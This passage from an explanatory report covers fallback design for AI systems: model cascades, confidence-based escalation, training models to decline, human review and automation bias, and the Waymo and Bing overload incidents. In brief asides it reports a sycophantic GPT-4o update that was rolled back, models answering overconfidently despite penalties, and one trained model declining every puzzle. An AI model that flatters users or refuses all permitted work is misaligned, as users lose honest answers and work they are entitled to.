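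The score equals the true gain only if the stronger model's answers are distributed like the correct ones. If both models read the top date on every receipt in the new layout, they never disagree on these receipts, and the score is always 0.

### Choosing before or after the first answer

A router can choose between a small and a large model based on the request alone. Requests sent to the large model then skip the small one, but the router can't use signs that the small model's answer is uncertain. In a cascade, the small model answers first and the operator escalates the request to the large model if the small model's confidence is too low, so escalated requests run through both models.

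Shaikh's method updates its estimate of the small model's success while that model is writing, and can stop it partway. In a first test on two coding models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the method gave better results than waiting for finished answers at the same cost.

Pishehvar and colleagues worked out when a cascade is cheaper than sending everything to the large model. If the confidence signal needs k runs of the small model, one run of the large model costs γ times as much, and a share r of requests escalates, the condition is

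k + rγ < γ, or γ > k / (1 − r)

If 30 percent of inputs are escalated, routing is cheaper than sending every input to the large model only when a run of the large model costs more than 1.4 times as much as a run of the small one, or more than 14 times as much if the small model runs ten times on each input.

Their main test used two of Google's Gemma models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, on 250 school maths problems. They estimated from the parameter counts that one run of the large model takes as much compute as 12 runs of the small one.

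| Policy | Correct | Cost per question, in small-model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Large model for every question | 48.4% | 12.0 |
| Ten samples, 56% escalated | 52.8% | 16.7 |
| Five samples, 50% escalated | 52.0% | 11.0 |
| Perfect choice between the two models | 57.2% | |

The ten-sample cascade used semantic entropy, and the five-sample one also used token probability. Escalating a random 56 percent of questions would have given 43.5 percent correct, so semantic entropy added about 9 points. The cascade beat the large model because the small model sometimes had the right answer when the large one didn't. But the lead was 11 questions out of 250, and the escalation rate was the best of several tried on those same questions, so an operator should expect a smaller lead on new ones.

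The signal identified the small model's errors (AUROC 0.87) better than it identified the errors the large model would fix (0.73). Both models answer easy questions correctly and the hardest ones incorrectly, so escalation helps most on questions of medium difficulty. A router using a signal that rises steadily with difficulty will first escalate the questions that neither model can answer.

Pishehvar and colleagues also tried deciding whether to escalate before the small model answered. They stored 150 questions with both models' results, found the stored questions most similar to each new one, and escalated if the large model had fixed the small model's errors on those. This took almost no computation per question, but its AUROC for detecting errors the large model would fix was only 0.57, versus 0.66 for sampling on the same questions. It would be a poor choice for unfamiliar inputs, which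 by definition have no close match in the store.

#### When careful escalation has nothing to gain

Pishehvar and colleagues define "headroom" differently, as the amount by which a perfect choice between two models beats the large model alone. It was 8.8 points on the school maths problems but only 2.1 on artificial arithmetic. In a small preliminary sample from PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, it was zero because the small model was never right when the large one was wrong. The large model got 28 percent right and the small one 12 percent.

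The large model was still 16 points better on PopQA, so escalation would have fixed some errors. But even perfect escalation would have left 72 percent of the answers wrong, because neither model had learned the facts. Pishehvar and colleagues conclude that such questions need a way to look up facts. Similarly, if a customer's photograph cuts off the purchase date, the marketplace should ask for another photograph instead of trying a larger model.

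#### Longer cascades

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found that adding one fallback model improved accuracy, but adding more rarely did. The study tested eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on five benchmarks and with nine scores for deciding when to escalate. Two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points.

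Bouchard also derived a formula that explains why a good confidence score may gain little. For two models, the average advantage over escalating the same number of questions at random is

v₁ × (A₁ − 0.5) − v₂ × (A₂ − 0.5)

Here v is a model's share of right answers times its share of wrong ones. A₁ is the AUROC of the small model's confidence in ranking its own right answers above its wrong ones, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same confidence in ranking the large model's right answers above its wrong ones.

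Suppose the small model is right 60 percent of the time, the large one 85 percent, and A₁ is 0.8. If A₂ is 0.6, the advantage is 0.24 × 0.3 − 0.1275 × 0.1, or about 5.9 points. If A₂ is also 0.8, the advantage falls to about 3.4 points, because low confidence now often means the question is hard for both models.

Bouchard found the same effect with simulated confidence scores, keeping A₁ at 0.9 while making the scores depend more and more on difficulty that all the models shared. The first escalation's advantage over random choice fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 on MMLU, and from 3.9 points to -1.1 on a set of competition maths problems.

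These results concern cascades made entirely of language models. A person at the end may add more than another model would, since a clerk can check facts that are missing from the request. The benchmarks didn't include a sudden change in the inputs, so they don't show how well a threshold set on old requests would work on new ones.

### Training a model to decline

An operator could also ask the model to say "I don't know" and escalate the input whenever it does. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that instructions alone rarely get models to do this. They gave 11 leading models of the time questions in maths, medicine and science, allowed them to decline, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which was up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically declined less than 1 percent of the questions and got more than 10 percent wrong.

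Their remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the rewards during training. The model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering with a chance p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it beats declining when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ at 10, the model should answer only if it has more than a 91 percent chance of being right. This is Chow's rule with c equal to 1/(1 + λ).

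Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with different penalties and tested them on hard competition maths. They arranged the versions in cascades, in which the version with the highest penalty tried each problem first. Whenever a version answered "I don't know", the problem went to the version with the next lower penalty.

| System | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Average runs |
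|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88.6% | About 0 | 11.4% | 1 |
| λ = 1 | 87.6% | About 6% | 6.3% | 1 |
| λ = 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 1 |
| Cascade, λ = 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |
| Cascade, λ = 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | About 0 | 10.0% | 1.58 |
| Most common of 16 answers, no penalty | 91.1% | About 0 | About 9% | 16 |

The full cascade performed almost as well as the 16-answer vote with about a tenth as many runs. But most of the benefit seems to come from the training. The λ = 1 version alone nearly halved the wrong answers and lost only one right answer in 100, and the four-version cascade did little better with 50 percent more runs. An operator with staff could use this version alone and send staff the 6 percent it declines to answer.

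The penalty must be set carefully, because on logic puzzles a smaller model trained with λ at 20 learned to decline everything. Training also requires many questions with answers that a program can check. The trained behaviour carried over from one set of medical exam questions to another, but a new receipt layout could be a bigger change, and a model never penalised for misreading that layout might still answer confidently.

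### Rules, earlier versions, questions, stops and people

Another language model may share the main model's mistakes, so the marketplace should also consider other fallbacks.

| Fallback | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Inputs where the answer follows from a few fields | Breaks when the format changes again |
| Previous version of the system | Faults that began with the operator's own update | Has the same trouble with new inputs |
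| Request for clarification | Inputs with missing or ambiguous information | Costs the user time, and the user may not know |
| Safe stop | Actions that are costly and hard to undo | Leaves the task unfinished |
| Person | Unusual cases that need judgment or outside information | Slow, expensive and limited in number |

A fixed rule would suit the new receipts. A short program could find the text "purchase date", read the date beside it and compare it with the partner's refund window. It would never confuse the two dates as long as the labels stayed the same. The program should pass a receipt to the staff if it finds no such label, or two of them.

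Reverting to the previous version of the assistant wouldn't help, because nobody had tested it on the new layout either. Restoring an earlier version works when the system has changed and the inputs haven't, as when OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Operators should keep the old model, prompt and settings together, since restoring only one of them creates an untested combination.

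A request for clarification should address the specific point in doubt. "Did you buy this kettle on 3 May?" is easier to answer than "Please resubmit your receipt." The assistant can send such a request only when it detects some uncertainty. If it makes errors with high confidence on a certain kind of receipt, the marketplace would have to send the question to every customer who submits one.

In a safe stop, the system takes no action and leaves everything as it was. An assistant that handles refunds could hold a request as "under review" instead of refusing it, so the customer waits longer but doesn't lose the money. Someone then has to review the held cases. An agent that has cancelled one flight but not yet booked another can't stop safely, so engineers have to decide in advance where it may stop.

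Staff can handle the widest range of cases, and their decisions provide the correct answers needed to test every other fallback. For the new receipts, the marketplace could start with staff and switch to the fixed rule once an engineer has written it and compared its decisions with the staff's. How well staff cope with the extra work is a separate problem.

### Setting up a class-level route

The marketplace first needs a rule that recognises the affected receipts before the assistant decides on them. The rule shouldn't depend on the failing part of the system. For example, if the assistant confuses the dates, a simple text search should identify the layout.

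Staff then test candidate rules on past traffic. Suppose they try three on a day's 10,000 requests:

| Rule | New receipts matched, of 200 | Other requests matched, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt comes from the partner shop | 200 | 0 |
| Receipt mentions a loyalty date | 190 | 300 |
| Loyalty date appears above purchase date | 185 | 10 |

The second rule would send the staff 300 requests a day that don't have the problem, at a cost of $600. The third misses 15 of the new receipts, which would leave about six errors a day. The first would miss another shop that adopted the same layout, and would keep catching the partner's receipts if the partner went back to its old layout, even though the rule looks perfect now. The marketplace could send a receipt to the staff if it matches either the first or the third rule. It should also run the rules on requests from before the change, which the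 third should almost never match.

A new fallback should start with a small, random share of the class. If 10 percent of the new receipts go to an untested model, staff can compare those 20 decisions a day with the assistant's decisions on the same receipts and see whether the fallback makes fewer mistakes. A bug in the routing software would also affect few customers. But sending all 200 receipts to the staff prevents 70 errors a day, while sending 20 prevents only seven, so two days at 10 percent would allow 126 avoidable errors. The marketplace's staff already handle refunds, so the marketplace should check for an hour or two that the receipts reach them correctly and then send the whole class.

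Once staff decide every receipt in the class, complaints about those receipts will fall even if the assistant hasn't improved. The marketplace should therefore keep comparing the assistant's decisions with the staff's on a random sample of the routed receipts. A second person should review any disagreements, since staff make mistakes too.

The marketplace should decide in advance when to stop routing receipts to staff. It could require the repaired assistant to make at most 10 errors on 200 consecutive receipts. If the assistant's true error rate has returned to the usual 3 percent, it will pass about 96 percent of the time, and if the rate is still 10 percent, it will pass only about 1 percent of the time. A stricter test, such as no errors in 100 receipts, might leave staff with the work indefinitely, because an assistant with the usual error rate would pass only 5 percent of the time.

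After the assistant passes, the marketplace can return 10 percent of this class of receipts to it, then the rest. The route needs an owner and a review date, in case nobody repairs the assistant or the partner changes its receipts again. A forgotten rule could later match an unrelated layout and send receipts to the staff even though the assistant handles them well.

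## When the fallback is overloaded or no better

In the refund example so far, staff have had time for every case and have got 95 percent of them right. Real fallbacks can be overloaded, less accurate, or both. The best-documented overload happened at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose driverless cars ask remote staff for help when they are unsure.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

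On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests still came in faster than staff could answer them.

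The timeline below combines Waymo's 2026 filing to California's utilities regulator with the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reaching the substation have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
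| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and some cars wait at dark intersections |
| After 5:14 pm | A disabled Waymo car stops an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| 6–8 pm | Reports of incidents to the city reach their peak |

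Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops for ordinary traffic, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

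The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two and a half hours on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. City officials concede that they can't fully separate the cars' effect from the power cut's, and that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

Waymo explained that its confirmation procedure dated from its early days, when caution mattered more than volume. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Marking a region applies one rule to a whole class of inputs, sending them back to the main system instead of to people. Its safety depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to cross.

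#### Criticism and new rules

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. He also called it "entirely foreseeable" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

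The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suspected that poor handling of the queue had added to the delays caused by the shortage of staff. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car could free several, but only if staff knew which car to answer first. He stressed that this was speculation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo blames the number of requests, but if the networks had failed completely, the cars could not have reached staff, however many were available.

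California later tightened its rules for driverless vehicles, though these are general rules and not a finding about the power cut. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their fleets out of a restricted emergency zone within two minutes, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency provisions to July 1, 2026. Three days later, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around the city's Fourth of July fireworks. The mayor then wrote to the state, citing reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

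### One cause, many requests for help

The power cut led hundreds of cars to request help at the same time, whereas requests with unrelated causes would have been spread over the day. It also increased calls to the city's 911 line by about 40 percent, so dispatchers needed Waymo's hotline when Waymo was busiest.

Suppose the marketplace's staff can review 600 cases a day and normally receive the refund assistant's 500 low-confidence decisions. If those cases are independent, the daily count will almost never reach 600 by chance, so the staff seem to have plenty of spare capacity. Then the partner shop changes its receipts, and the marketplace routes all of them to staff. Later, other shops adopt the same layout.

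| | Normal day | 200 new receipts a day | 500 new receipts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence cases from other requests | 500 | 490 | 475 |
| Routed receipts | 0 | 200 | 500 |
| Cases arriving | 500 | 690 | 975 |
| Added to the backlog each day | 0 | 90 | 375 |
| Waiting after five days | 0 | 450 | 1,875 |

The original 200 receipts are already too many. At 500 receipts a day, the backlog after five days is 1,875 cases, or just over three days' work. If engineers then repair the assistant and arrivals return to 500 a day, the staff can review only 100 backlogged cases a day, so they need almost 19 more days to clear them all.

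Distribution shifts often have a single cause that affects many inputs at once, such as a new form, a software update or a holiday. For example, one routine change at Anthropic greatly increased the misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests. An operator that plans for the average number of escalations, or even for the usual variation, will have too few staff when it needs them most.

### Do people correct the model?

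Reviewers who have enough time may still accept a wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

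A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a much smaller effect. Experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38, so the experts ended up slightly worse off. Time pressure didn't make these new mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

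The 38 cases are 7 percent of all assessments, including those where the AI's advice was right, so the rate after wrong advice must be higher. The pathologists had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this order reduces over-reliance, so it may explain part of the difference from the radiologists.

Other results suggest that automation bias depends heavily on the reviewers and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias rates of 9.0 percent among the general public and 3.9 percent among cadets at the US Military Academy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A refund clerk can check a labelled date in seconds, so the marketplace's staff would probably do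 better than radiologists, though they would do worse if they had to fill in a form to overrule the assistant.

Adding a person doesn't guarantee better decisions, even on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. It also cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the harm.

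Suppose marketplace staff see the assistant's decision on each of the 200 new receipts and accept 30 percent of its 80 wrong ones. That leaves 24 errors. If they get 5 percent of the other 176 receipts wrong as usual, the total is about 33 errors instead of 10, and headroom falls from 35 percentage points to about 24. The marketplace can avoid most of the extra errors by hiding the assistant's decision until the clerk has entered one, which also gives it independent decisions to compare with the assistant's.

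### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

Rules for deferring to a person usually treat that person's accuracy as fixed. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83 percent in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. They therefore keep Mozannar and Sontag's deferral rule but let the person's chance of being right change over time.

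One version of the system learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a work session. Another uses a network with a memory of whether the person's recent checked answers were right. The main test used small images and simulated experts whose accuracy over a session was modeled on that of three real annotators. The version with memory raised overall accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 percent for the first annotator, from 91.5 to 93.7 for the second and from 93.9 to 94.8 for the third. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

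Most of the gain came from learning when each annotator's accuracy usually fell. Withholding all feedback about recent answers made results at most 0.36 points worse. An operator might get much of the benefit by measuring its reviewers' accuracy by hour and scheduling breaks or difficult cases accordingly. The evidence for other tasks is weaker because the experts on chest X-rays and hate speech were entirely simulated, and the researchers exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to compare.

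The method could backfire on the new receipts. When staff tire, it gives more cases to the model, based on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The refund assistant is overconfident on these receipts, so the method would send them back to the assistant, although even a tired clerk would probably do better. A rule that sends all receipts of this kind to staff should override this kind of scheduling.

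### A second model with the same weakness

Another model could take the overflow, but its average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it would handle those requests. Suppose it gets 98 percent of ordinary refund requests right but also reads the top date on every receipt. It would make the same mistakes as the assistant on the new layout, so sending those receipts to it would not reduce errors.

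The marketplace can test for this with the 50 new receipts staff have already labelled. A model with the assistant's 40 percent error rate should get about 20 wrong, while one with a 15 percent error rate should get seven or eight wrong.

Two models can also fail together because they share servers. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at Microsoft's search engine Bing, where a new feature increased calls to a model service that several other functions used. A traffic spike lasting under ten minutes then overloaded the service in one data centre. The service protected itself by doing less work, but other programs kept calling it. The share of repeated searches that returned identical results fell from about 90 to 63 percent and took over four hours to recover.

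The feature had passed its test on a small share of traffic, where there was enough capacity. Similarly, sending 10 percent of a class to a new fallback can reveal wrong decisions, but it shows little about how the fallback will perform under the full load.

### Unequal abstention

Escalating uncertain inputs can raise average accuracy while giving some groups worse answers. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. As a model declined more inputs, the accuracy gap between groups often widened, and for some groups accuracy fell on the inputs it still answered.

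This happens when a model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Suppose the assistant reads 100 handwritten receipts and gets 40 wrong, 36 of them with high confidence. It gets the other 60 right, but only 24 with high confidence. If it escalates the 40 low-confidence receipts to staff, it keeps 60 and gets 36 of those wrong, so the error rate on the receipts it handles rises from 40 to 60 percent. The staff get about two of their 40 wrong. Total errors fall only from 40 to about 38, and the marketplace has paid for 40 reviews.

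When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for all of them.

Waiting times can also become unequal. If the fallback has a three-day backlog, the partner's customers wait that long for a refund that other customers get at once. An operator that counts only wrong decisions would record routing these customers to the fallback as a success.

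### Faults that a working fallback hides

A fallback that works well removes the pressure to fix the system it replaces. Risvik and colleagues' HiLO system protects Bing from overload by switching the whole search engine to one of several modes that use less computing, each tested in advance. Bing once switched modes every day for over two weeks, in several data centres, because a model didn't have enough computing capacity. Error rates and the main measure of search quality stayed within their limits, so the problem looked less serious than it was.

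In controlled experiments, even the mildest of these modes reduced Bing's rate of very fresh results by about 11 percent, a difference that users may have noticed but the main measure did not capture. The team now tracks how often, how deeply and for how long the system runs in these modes, and treats unusually deep or long use caused by one model as a serious incident.

The marketplace could do the same with its routes. If 200 receipts go to staff every day for two weeks, the reviews cost $5,600, even if customers have stopped complaining. An alarm on the number of routed cases, or on a route's age, would draw attention to that cost.

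### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act covers human oversight and backup plans for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires that a system's overseers be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias). Awareness may not be enough, since the best-supported remedies change the order of decisions or the effort needed to check them.

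Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It allows robustness to be achieved through redundancy, among other ways, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Neither article sets a maximum waiting time or a minimum number of reviewers.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

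### Reserve staff, priorities, safe stops and drills

Operators can reply that overload has known solutions. The simplest is reserve capacity. To handle 500 new receipts, the marketplace would need capacity for 375 more reviews a day at $2 each, or $750 a day. Keeping that many extra staff all year would be wasteful, but the marketplace could train people in other departments to help at short notice.

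Until the extra staff arrive, the current staff should first review the cases where a review prevents the most errors. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 25 percent of its ordinary low-confidence decisions and 40 percent of the new receipts, while staff are wrong 5 percent of the time. Then 100 reviews prevent 20 errors among the ordinary cases and 35 among the receipts. The staff should therefore review all 500 receipts and the 100 least certain ordinary cases, and let the assistant decide the other 375. This avoids a backlog but causes about 75 more errors a day than reviewing every case. Those errors cost $2,250, so the extra staff are still worth paying for.

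Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had created a triage system for urgent problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

A safe stop reduces the need for staff only if the stopped system does no harm while it waits. This is true of a refund marked "under review" but not of a car stopped in a traffic lane. Smith wants the engineering standard for automated driving to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Operators can also suspend service in advance. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Waymo agreed to do this in San Francisco before heavy rain and unusually high tides in November 2026. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that such restrictions can work for a while but are not a permanent answer, because people such as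 night cleaners and hospital staff still need to travel.

Drills can test all of this in advance. San Francisco wants regulators to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans, test them in joint exercises, and update them as their fleets grow. Bing already runs regular tests at about twice its normal peak traffic. In two of these tests with HiLO, search quality didn't fall, but in nine real surges in January 2026 it fell by up to 0.425 points, within the limit of 0.5. Risvik and colleagues point out that real surges give a better idea of the effect because the tests are short and increase traffic gradually.

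A convincing drill would therefore be sudden and long. The marketplace could send its staff 475 extra cases a day for a week without warning, including some with known answers and some that show staff a wrong decision by the assistant. It would record the longest wait, the staff's accuracy at each hour and the share of wrong decisions they corrected. Waymo could similarly simulate a blackout across its whole fleet and publish the number of requests per dark signal, the longest wait for an answer, and how often staff told a car not to cross.

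An operator's announcement that it has fixed a problem is much weaker evidence. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had again entered active construction zones. Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.
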